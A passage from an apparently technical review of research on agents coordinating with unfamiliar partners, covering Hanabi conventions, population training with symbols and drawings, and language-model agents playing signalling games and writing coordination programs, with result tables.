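| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

If the shuffle is fair and the players use only what they have seen in the game, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. It doesn't prove that the two players share a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards also produces a gap. A gap near zero can occur because a player mostly plays cards that can't fail, as the rule-based agents did.

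People seem to look for extra meaning whoever their partner is. They took similar risks with three AI partners, judging by what the hints literally said. But their plays failed 14.4% of the time with a partner that chose hints to prompt the action it wanted and also interpreted the person's hints, and 34.4% of the time with one that did neither. When people with an AI partner played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% of the plays failed, more than the predicted 72.2%. In human pairs, 22.3% of such plays failed. Perhaps people saw signals in the AI partners' behaviour that weren't there.

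In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared people and off-belief agents situation by situation. The average difference in the gap fell from 15.9 points at level one to 4.1 at level two. In the situations where both populations used conventions, people were not significantly closer to level five than to level two. The Clone Bot scores also improved clearly at level two but little after that.

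The higher levels mostly learned to play a card as soon as the partner had named its colour. At level five, this accounted for 40% of plays, compared with 29% for people. The agents almost never learned the "finesse", in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different one, the expected failure rate based on the hints' literal meaning was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents whose beliefs are based on a fixed earlier policy may be unable to express such a hint. The human games come from a community that teaches these conventions, so casual players may use them less.

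The researchers also tested what happens when agents lose a convention. Blocking the immediate response to colour hints lowered level five's score from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Blocking eight common kinds of play together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. Agents can apparently make up for one missing convention more easily than for several, so a small loss with one new partner may not predict the loss with a partner who differs in more ways.

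### A robot that expects the parcel on time

A robotics experiment found a similar problem with timing instead of hints. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a giver, with both sides learning by self-play. The receivers from two training runs completed 95% and 89.5% of handovers with their own givers, and 96% and 79.5% with the giver from the other run. With scripted givers not used in training, each receiver completed only 30.5%.

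The two learned givers always began to move at once, because they shared the receiver's reward and waiting would have delayed it. The receivers also trained with stored earlier versions of the giver, but these had the same timing, so the receivers learned to reach for the parcel at a fixed moment. When the researchers made each receiver's own giver wait one second, success fell to 6% in one run and 33.5% in the other.

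The researchers then continued training with givers that waited a random time of up to one second. Success with the scripted givers rose to about 80% in both runs, while the same amount of extra training without the delays brought it to only 35% and 41%.

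## Training in groups: symbols and sketches

The robot receivers got better at handovers after practising with givers whose timing varied. Designers can also create variety by training many agents together and changing their partners from round to round, so that no agent can rely on one partner's habits. This helps agents communicate within their group when the messages are arbitrary symbols, but it doesn't help them communicate with outsiders unless they use drawings, in which case it can.

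### The score of a group

Suppose a group has N agents, each with a sender's rule π1 and a receiver's rule π2. If every pairing is equally likely, training maximises

J_group = (1/N²) · Σ J(π1^i, π2^j),

summed over every sender i and every receiver j. For N = 1, this is the self-play score of one sender and one receiver.

In the game with two equally likely targets and two messages, a pair's success rate is (1 + ab)/2, with a describing the sender's rule and b the receiver's. Averaging over all pairs gives

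J_group = (1 + āb̄)/2,

where ā and b̄ are the group's averages. The score is 1 only if every a and every b equals 1, or every one equals −1. A sender with the opposite code would fail with all the receivers, so the objective forces the group to agree.

However, both codes score 1, and a larger group is no more likely to settle on one than the other. At the start of training, ā and b̄ are usually closer to zero in a larger group, but their sum is still as likely to be positive as negative. Two separately trained groups therefore end up with the same code half the time, and the expected score between them is ½, as it is for pairs. With K equally likely targets and K messages, permuting the messages for everyone in the group leaves J_group unchanged. There are again K! perfect codes, and strangers succeed with probability 1/K on average, whatever the size of their groups.

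Group training, like the cross-play objective, requires each sender to work with several receivers. But the receivers in its own group have adjusted to the sender during training, unlike a receiver from another group.

If there are more messages than targets, even senders in the same group can use different messages for the same target. With two targets and four messages, one sender could use messages 1 and 2 while another uses 3 and 4. Every pair succeeds if all receivers read 1 and 3 as the first target and 2 and 4 as the second.

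### Groups that use symbols

Studies across many human languages report that larger communities tend to have more regular and transparent languages, according to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024). This gave researchers a reason to expect better languages from larger groups of agents. However, *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found that simply enlarging a community of neural networks did not consistently improve its language.

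Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) compared groups of 1, 10 and 50 sender-receiver pairs in *Emergent Communication at Scale*. The senders described photographs using ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the receivers chose among 1,024 candidates. On photographs of faces, accuracy with new images was 89.0% for one pair, 91.1% for ten and 90.7% for fifty. On the more varied ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell slightly as the groups grew, from 96.1% to 95.8% and 95.3%. The best of ten separately trained single pairs matched or beat the group of fifty on both datasets.

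All these test partners came from the same group. Chaabouni and colleagues also introduced new receivers, but trained them on the senders' messages before measuring their success, so the study did not test how well agents communicate with partners they had not trained with. It found little benefit from group size for new images. One result suggests that separate runs differed. When single pairs trained on ImageNet had to describe faces, one pair scored 27.9% and another 68.5%, although their ImageNet scores had differed by only 0.23 points.

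*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) explains why group size might matter so little. With the logarithmic reward, the best receiver for a group reports the Bayesian posterior for the group's average sender, just as it would for a single sender. If all receivers reach this optimum, the senders' joint objective has the same form as for one pair, with the average sender replacing the single one, so it does not depend on group size. Any effect of size must then come from the course of training or from something the designer adds.

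This optimum also allows the senders to keep separate languages, as in the example with four messages. To prevent this, Michel and colleagues used a method they call partitioning. They trained each receiver only on messages from its own agent's sender, while senders still earned rewards from other agents' receivers. A sender could therefore succeed with another agent only by using messages that the other agent would use itself.

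They tested it on rings of 20 agents, where each agent trained only with itself and its two neighbours. New partners were agents from the same ring that had never trained together. One dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs and the other of abstract objects with four attributes:

| Accuracy | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, partitioned | Attributes, ordinary training | Attributes, partitioned |
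|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New partners in the ring | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

With ordinary training on ImageNet, accuracy for more distant pairs rose at first, then fell as agents specialised in their neighbours' languages. It dropped almost to zero for agents only two places apart. Giving each agent more neighbours also solved the problem. On the attribute data, ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy with new partners when each agent had four neighbours and 98.1% when it had six.

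These new partners differ from those in cross-play because a chain of shared partners connects any two agents in a ring, and a code can spread along it. No such chain connects agents in separate rings. Partitioning makes a ring settle on one language, but the ring would score the same if all its agents permuted their symbols in the same way.

In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) trained a group whose members were much less alike. They took seven vision networks that differed in design, training data or training method, froze them, and added small trainable layers for sending and reading messages. Each message was a list of 16 or 64 numbers instead of symbols. After joint training, the 49 pairings of senders and receivers averaged 96.8% accuracy at picking the target from 64 candidates with the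 shorter messages, and 98.2% with the longer ones.

Again, all 49 pairings came from the group. Newcomers with other vision networks learned the code quickly, often within one pass through the data, but they did so by training with the group's frozen members. Representing the world in similar ways evidently makes a code easier to learn, but it needn't determine which code agents learn. The receivers in this study compare a message with each candidate by the angle between two lists of numbers. Rotating all the messages and all the candidates' representations together preserves every angle, so a free channel of this kind has infinitely many equally good codes.

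Testing agents within their own group is still common. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) measures how often two agents from the same group of ten use the same symbol for the same scene. Two groups could both score perfectly on this measure while using different codes.

### Sixteen groups that draw

In June 2026, Kim tested agents from separate groups and had them draw instead of sending symbols. A sender draws the target image as 20 straight lines, each defined by its endpoints' coordinates. A program renders the lines as a small picture. As with the simulated robot arm, training can trace the receiver's errors back to the position of each line.

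The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The receiver chose among ten images, one from each class, so a random guess was right 10% of the time.

For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups that had no contact with one another. Within a group, every sender trained with every receiver. Groups of different sizes need different amounts of training, which could distort the comparison. Equal updates per agent would give pairs in large groups less practice together, while equal updates per pair would give agents in large groups far more training. Kim therefore trained each group until it reached a fixed accuracy among its own members, 0.95 for the digits and 0.60 for the photographs.

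Each group's senders then drew for the receivers of the other 15 groups, giving 240 directed pairings of groups:

| | Digits, groups of 1 | Digits, groups of 256 | Photographs, groups of 1 | Photographs, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within the group when training stopped | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean accuracy with strangers | 0.229 | 0.898 | 0.157 | 0.460 |

Guessing would score 0.1. For the largest groups, strangers' improvement over that score was about 94% of the in-group improvement for digits and 72% for photographs. For groups of one, it was 15% and 11%.

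For digits, the mean score was 0.898, but the median pairing scored 0.974. Half of the pairings therefore scored at least 0.974, and the other half must have averaged no more than 0.82. Some large groups evidently still disagreed about some digits.

The improvement with group size persisted when Kim changed the accuracy at which training stopped, the number of lines or the number of candidates, although these checks used groups of at most 32. It also appeared with photographs of faces, where both agents saw the same image of the target instead of two different ones. Making the networks more than four times larger without enlarging the group had no systematic effect, so the gain doesn't simply come from more parameters.

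### Why larger groups might draw alike

Kim proposes that agents in a large group can't rely on any partner's quirks, so they rely on the target's appearance, which everyone can see. If so, separate groups would make similar drawings. Four kinds of evidence bear on this proposal.

Kim measured the variation between agents by comparing the drawings that two senders made of the same image, pixel by pixel, and the scores that two receivers gave to the candidates. As groups grew, members of the same group became less alike and members of different groups became more alike. At the largest sizes, variation within groups was close to variation between groups. This supports the claim that groups converge, though it doesn't show what they converge on. It also rules out the idea that large groups succeed by making all their members identical.

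The total number of training steps is weaker evidence. It grew roughly in proportion to the group's size, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the size. Kim infers that agents weren't learning a separate code for each partner, which seems right. But a group that settled on one arbitrary code would show the same pattern, because each agent would have only one code to learn however many partners it had.

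In Kim's control experiments, some groups had one receiver and many senders, and others had one sender and many receivers. The amount of training also grew linearly for these groups, but their accuracy with agents from other groups improved much more slowly than that of fully connected groups. Linear growth in training is therefore compatible with poor communication between groups. The controls do support another part of the proposal, that both senders and receivers need varied partners. A lone sender can keep its quirks because all its receivers can learn them.

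The most direct evidence comes from comparing drawings with a reference set of "iconic" ones. To make this set, Kim trained senders, without any receiver, to draw pictures that a frozen image classifier would process much like the original images. Larger groups produced drawings closer to the reference, both in their pixels and in a more abstract representation. Agents whose drawings were closer to the reference also did better with unfamiliar partners, with correlations between distance and accuracy from −0.50 to −0.74.

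A correlation of that size accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the variation in accuracy. Kim concludes that resemblance fundamentally mediates the effect of group size, which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports. The calculation pools agents from groups of all sizes, so it would show a correlation even if larger groups improved accuracy for some other reason and also happened to produce more iconic drawings. Comparing agents from groups of the same size would be a better test.

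Drawings might also move closer to the reference by becoming less extreme, which would bring them closer to almost any typical drawing. A researcher could check this by measuring their distance from iconic drawings of the wrong targets. An intervention would be a better test, such as rewarding resemblance in small groups and seeing whether agents outside the group then understand the drawings. Even the largest groups' drawings remain too abstract for people to recognise, so if the groups do share a resemblance to the targets, it is one that these networks can use and people cannot. All the groups used the same network design, and agents with different designs might not converge as well.

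### Would it work with arbitrary symbols?

J_group alone doesn't favour drawings that look like their targets. It would be the same if everyone in a group swapped the drawings for 3 and 8, provided the networks could learn the new code. An energy cost gives strangers shared structure by making some codes score higher than others. With drawings, that structure has to come from learning, because the networks find some equally good codes more easily than others. Even the groups of one scored 0.229 on digits, whereas the average over the K! codes of a ten-symbol channel would be 0.1.

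Ordinary symbols lack this advantage. Networks usually represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* that all such vectors are equally far apart, so no symbol is more like one symbol than another. If training treats all symbols alike, enlarging the group can't raise the expected score between groups above 1/K. Kim did not train symbolic groups for comparison, and the earlier symbolic studies tested agents within their own groups, so this prediction rests on the symmetry argument rather than a matched experiment.

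Tucker and colleagues let agents learn a position for each symbol in a continuous space. In a game with nine landmarks, the agents gave nearby landmarks similar symbols. This kind of structure can reduce the number of likely codes. Suppose four targets differ only in size and four messages only in pitch, and training always gives neighbouring pitches to neighbouring sizes. Only two codes are then possible, one in which pitch rises with size and one in which it falls. Agents that had not trained together would succeed half the time on average, compared with a quarter of the time if the codes were arbitrary.

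To get from half to all, the agents need something that fixes the direction. Drawings may provide it because a message and its target are both pictures. Tucker and colleagues provided it from outside for agents that had to understand people. They placed the agents' symbols where a language model of word meanings places English words, and added a small set of examples. The agents then responded appropriately to English phrases they had not met in training. But two designers who use the same model of word meanings have already agreed on most of a code.

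### Aligning messages within a team

Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, encouraged agreement more directly by training agents to send similar messages when they are in the same situation. The training loss is lower when messages that teammates send within a few steps of each other are similar and messages from different episodes are dissimilar. Each message is a list of four numbers.

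The method made teammates' messages more alike. When agents in a predator-prey game received identical observations, their messages had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The next best method, which trains agents to send messages that can be used to reconstruct their observations, reached 0.89.

Lo and colleagues then mixed agents from different training runs. In the chasing game, four agents had to surround each prey. In the other game, three agents searched a grid for a goal, with at most 512 steps to reach it:

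| Training method | Chasing prey: reward | Finding the goal: steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −17.2 ± 5.1 | 469 ± 15 |
| Reconstructing one's own observation | −37.9 ± 7.2 | 480 ± 15 |
| Reward for responding to messages | −27.1 ± 2.9 | 492 ± 6 |
| Passing gradients between agents | −22.9 ± 2.0 | 476 ± 16 |

Contrastive learning scored highest in both games, but its lead in the second is within the spread of the scores. All four methods did badly in absolute terms. A team that stood still in the chasing game would receive only a small penalty per step and score well above −17.2.

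The loss depends only on how similar messages are. If a whole team swapped the first and third numbers in every message, all similarities would stay the same. The four numbers can appear in 24 orders, so teams from different runs can each be perfectly aligned internally and still misread each other. The agents also learned how to move as a team, which could cause further failures unrelated to messages.

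### Practising against several conventions

Groups lose much of their variety in training because their members adjust to each other. A designer can preserve it by training one agent as a best response to a fixed pool of separately trained partners. The agent learns to follow whatever convention its partner uses. But Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that if every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent never learns that some partners could switch to a better one.

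Their method, published in October 2026, has four steps:

1. Train a population of agents by self-play.
2. Calculate the cross-play matrix and group together agents that succeed with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train adaptive partners, each on several of the conventions but never on all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

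The final agent has to find out what its partner can do. In one 20-round game, both players score by choosing the same action. When the partner was committed to the least valuable action, the agent tried others for three to six rounds before matching it. Agents from most other methods matched it within one to three rounds.

Sriraman and colleagues also used a game of meeting at one of six landmarks and a manufacturing task with five possible products. The table shows scores as percentages of a reference return when every convention has a different value. It uses the version of the method that groups agents by clustering, and compares it with the best of seven alternatives in each case:

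| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best alternative | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Trying other conventions lowers the score only slightly here, even with partners that can't change. The loss was larger in some other versions of the tasks. When only some of the manufacturing conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3.

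None of these tasks is a referential game, and the method would need changes to work in one. The agent discovers its partner's convention by acting and watching the response, so it needs several rounds. With a single message on a free channel, a receiver that had practised with every possible code would still not know which one the sender was using. There would also be too many codes to train a partner for each. The experiments involved a handful of conventions, but ten targets and ten messages allow 3,628,800 perfect codes. The agent would therefore have to learn how to pick up an unfamiliar code, as Cope and Schoots's receivers did when the sender named the targets first.

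## Language-model agents without a shared code

An agent that learns from scratch identifies a message only by its position in a list. A language model gets a description of the game in words, which say that a light can be on or off and that the pet is a cat or a dog. Two models given the same description therefore share labels, which other-play assumes they lack. Swapping the cat and the dog leaves the payoffs unchanged but changes the words, and the words may make models favor one code over the other. If nearly all models favored the same code, two models paired for the first time could communicate through a channel that doesn't reduce their payoff.

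Two studies from November 2026, with two researchers in common, tested how well this works, and their results seem to conflict. Hayler and colleagues found that language models coordinate badly even in tiny games, while Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by language models beat every earlier method in two much larger games.

### One generated policy in place of one training run

Hayler and colleagues compare two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game, its role and the history of play, and replies with its next action. A code agent receives the description and writes a Python program for both players. A model and its prompt take the place of the learning rule, and each program the model writes corresponds to one training run.

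Half of a program can be paired with the other half of the same program, half of another program written by the same model, or half of a program written by a different model. A text agent can be paired only with another instance of the same model or with a different model. The prompts included an explanation of cross-play and an instruction to do well at it.

The nine games include cat-and-dog, two ten-round versions of it, two versions of the card game Tiny Hanabi, a repeated lever game and a payoff-matrix game. In the other two, the agents must pass each other in a narrow tunnel or cross a fragile bridge. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, playing as text agents, both often failed in seven of the nine games, even when each played with another instance of itself.

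### Two natural readings of one light

In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can always earn 5 by removing the wall if Bob names the pet he sees. The code agents mostly used the light instead:

| Model that wrote the program | Self-play | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
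| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

The middle column uses only three pairs of programs per model, so its figures are rough. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro still stand out, because each is almost perfectly compatible with itself but does worst with the other models. A designer who tested only separate runs of one model would have rated these two highest. Other-play agents had the same weakness in Hanabi, where every run relied on rank hints.

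Text agents from different models also scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took a deliberately switched-on light as a warning and guessed "dog" without considering leaving for 0.5.

Several models had no code. Hayler and colleagues asked each text agent for Alice's move 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so their signal carried no information. This is probably because a text agent decides after seeing one pet and never has to write down what it would do for the other, so it can choose "on" as the natural signal for a cat in one game and for a dog in the next.

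The researchers then told the agents that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. This could have justified using the light, since a model with a consistent idea of the natural code would earn 10 with its copy. The agents shared no code with their copies, but they behaved as if they did. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of games, but after the change it did so in only about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, and this fell to about 50%.

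### When wording helps and when it harms

Code agents often tried to derive a code from the order of the words. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant a cat. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant a cat. Hayler and colleagues call the first method lexicographical, but alphabetical order also puts "off" before "on". Two agents could therefore agree to use alphabetical order and still choose opposite codes if one of them mistakenly put "on" first.

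The same thing happened in a ten-round version of the game, where Alice sends "square" or "circle" to indicate a blue or a red lever. Grok 4.1 Fast kept the order of the words in the prompt, so "square" meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted them alphabetically, so "circle" meant blue. Each described its choice as one that other models would also make. Programs written by different models averaged 25 points in this game, although Alice could have earned 50 by revealing the lever in every round.

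In another version, Alice presses a labelled button, and a hidden random rule, fixed for all ten rounds, determines which signal Bob sees. Bob can't rely on the words, so he has to learn the signals from the results. Programs by different models averaged 51 in this version. The scores vary too much for a firm comparison, but the higher average fits what Cope and Schoots found with channel permutation, which also pushes the receiver to learn the code during the encounter.

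Rewording a game for a language model is roughly like randomly relabelling it for a trained network, since both change the names and keep the payoffs. Translation can even reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Hayler and colleagues tested text agents by translating the game into German and, separately, by replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light. With coloured lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. An agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would have played the same way in every version.

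Tiny Hanabi shows both effects of wording in nearly the same game. Each player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. If both players choose B, they always earn 8. They can earn 10 every time only if the first player uses A and C to signal which card they hold.

| Version | Self-play | Programs by different models | Both play B |
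|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 8 |
| One best code | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8 |

With two equally good codes, agents without shared labels could earn at most 8. Nearly all the language models matched A with 1 and C with 2, and earned more. In the other version, the payoffs single out the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, so agents need no labels to find it. Some programs used that code, but the wording had added a second plausible one, and other programs still matched the letters to the numbers in order. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote a program that signalled card 1 with A and card 2 with B.

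Hayler and colleagues designed other games to create this conflict. In one, the agents can coordinate on either a lever with a payoff of 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose based on the payoffs in all of these games.

### Hints that resemble their targets

The hint-guess game, from *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), is a referential game with meaningful messages. A hinter and a guesser each hold cards marked with a number and a letter. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from its own hand. It can show an identical card if it has one, or otherwise a card with the same number or letter.

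Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter holds 1B and 3C. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show 1B, so when the hinter shows 3C, the guesser can infer that the target is 2A. People make this inference readily, and so did the text agents. In a test with four models, the hinters always chose the card a person would choose in three types of game. In the hardest type, which combined partial resemblance with this kind of exclusion, they did so in 94% of 48 games, and their partners found the target in 92%.

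The failures came from agents that looked for a cleverer code. In one game, the hinter showed 1B to indicate the target, 1B. GPT-5.4 held that card, but it had worked out a code that could distinguish four of its five cards. In that code, 1B stood for a different card, so GPT-5.4 guessed 1A.

Code agents routinely sorted both hands and matched cards by position, so a hint's meaning depended on its rank in a list. None of their programs used exclusion. A text agent only has to interpret one hint, but a program has to cover every possible deal, which may lead the model to look for a general formula. Such a formula can give a perfect self-play score while discarding the resemblance that a stranger would have understood.

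### More reasoning doesn't reliably help

Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both fairly small, played the original cat-and-dog game almost ideally. They removed the wall when playing Alice, and when playing Bob they left if they saw only the light. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did far worse.

Giving a model more room to reason also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often imagined a convention that its partner would share. Hayler and colleagues report a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at the three levels each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend. Newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer:

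| Share of games in which Alice removes the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

An independent study, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in games without messages. Models had to choose the same answer as an unknown partner, on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score was the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, which is the cross-play score of a matching game. In the two models tested with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate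 argument and then picked the first option in the shuffled list.

The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people often relied on cultural knowledge. Asking the models for the option most salient to humans made little difference, but asking for the most culturally relevant one raised their performance to human level or above. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family agreed more often, so compatibility within one family is again a poor predictor of compatibility with models outside it.

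### Principles that designers can share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a "coordination-friendly definition", and add it to their agents' prompts. The text contains general principles and no code for any particular game, so it fits the rule in zero-shot coordination that designers may share ideas for an algorithm but not its results.

Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid a policy that uses a signalling convention an equivalent one could replace, or that gives two symmetric players roles that could be swapped. This puts the reasoning behind other-play into words. The model has to identify the symmetries itself, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

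The written principles worked very well in cat-and-dog, where every game played with them earned exactly 5. Four models played in all 16 combinations as Alice and Bob, with five games per combination. Without help, the combinations' average scores ranged from −1 to 7, with an overall mean of 3.3. Showing the models examples of good coordination in three other games raised the mean to 4.3, but some combinations still failed.

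Results in other games were less even. These are the scores of text agents paired with another instance of the same model:

| Game | Score from always playing safe | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | 5 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten rounds | 50 | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Ten rounds, hidden button rule | 50 | 82.0 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
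| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |

In the ten-round games, following the principles lowered the agents' scores by up to almost half. Any code they could have formed during play would have been arbitrary at the start, so they revealed the lever every time. Agents trained with off-belief learning would lose points in the same way.

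The bridge game shows another form of excess caution. The agents lose 1 point every turn, and 1,000 points if the bridge collapses, which happens when both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. With the principles, Grok's agents no longer made the bridge collapse, and their average score rose from −150 to −16. But they more often waited for each other, and the share of very slow or failed crossings rose from 14% to 30%. One agent has to go first, and any rule for choosing which one looks arbitrary.

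Code agents benefited less. The average score between different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in cat-and-dog, but fell from 9.5 to 7.1 in the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes. The principles led some agents away from an alphabetical code that nearly all of them had shared. That code was arbitrary under the definition, since another would have served equally well, but it worked because the models agreed on it.

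The researchers also used language models to improve the text. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for cat-and-dog and the bridge game, and a critic revised each program separately to comply with a candidate text. The candidate's score was the average cross-play between the revised programs. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and the search kept the highest-scoring candidates. This method trains directly on the cross-play objective, which is rare. It carries less risk of producing one large team with a private code, because the search adjusts only the text, which all designers would share.

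The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It advises an agent to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that depend on one unstated rationale. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the hand-written version did, even as a text agent, a type of agent the search had never used. Programs by different models improved modestly. Separate programs by the same model did not improve when the search hadn't used that model.

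### Coding agents in a shared kitchen

Chirra and colleagues gave language-model coding agents up to two hours to write a program, run it, study the results and revise it. Each agent run started from scratch, with the same instructions worded differently. Since the agents could measure only self-play scores, they had to judge which program would do best with independently written partners.

One of the test games, Overcooked V2, is close to a referential game. Two agents cook together, and in the layouts tested one of them can see the required recipe while the other has to find it out. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The table shows cross-play scores between separate runs of each method:

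| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Self-play networks | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching what goes into the pot, simple layout | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Watching what goes into the pot, wide layout | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| A button that displays the recipe, simple layout | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| A button that displays the recipe, ring layout | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
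| A code formed during play, simple layout | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| A code formed during play, wide layout | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In Yokai, where players group hidden cards by colour, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 between runs with nine cards, compared with 4.8 for other-play. In a version with imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 and other-play scored 0. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in 25 games.

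The last two kitchen layouts are the most relevant to learning a code. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the sender places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook then uses. It repeats signals that worked and tries another if the cook does nothing. The cook can adapt too, because its program treats a change of signal after cooking has begun as a correction. In a program by Claude Fable 5.1, the sender keeps a fixed signal and the cook weighs 17 hypotheses about what an unfamiliar sender's position or direction might mean.

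Some agents also compensated for the missing cross-play feedback. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own alternative partners, found that some couldn't read its signal, and revised the program to switch signals when a cook seemed to misread the current one.

### Whether the findings conflict

Chirra and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models and repeated refinement, and they tested this by also having models write a program in a single pass, as in the earlier study. These are some of the cross-play scores:

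| Model | Recipe button, simple: one pass | Refined | Code formed in play, wide: one pass | Refined | Yokai, nine cards: one pass | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 82 | 14 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 129 | 101 | 202 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 132 | 137 | 185 | 177 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs beat the best trained networks in nine of ten settings, so the model accounts for much of the improvement. Refined programs scored higher than single-pass programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. Tools without test results did not reliably help, since a coding agent's first submission beat the single-pass program in only eight of the 30.

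The prompts probably explain less. Both teams told the code-writing models that their partners would be strangers and warned them about incompatible conventions. Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same wording, which should have made agreement easier. Instructions do matter, though. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

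Better models alone don't explain the different results, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. As a text agent at high effort, it removed the wall in only 11% of cat-and-dog games. As a coding agent, it scored 129 between runs in the simple kitchen with the recipe button. Pressing the button is much like removing the wall, since the sender loses 5 points to show the target in both games. However, the agent wrote and tested a program for the kitchen, while it chose a single action in the cat-and-dog game. The games also differ in how much a misunderstanding matters, because a cook can recover from one during a 400-step kitchen episode, while Bob has only one guess.

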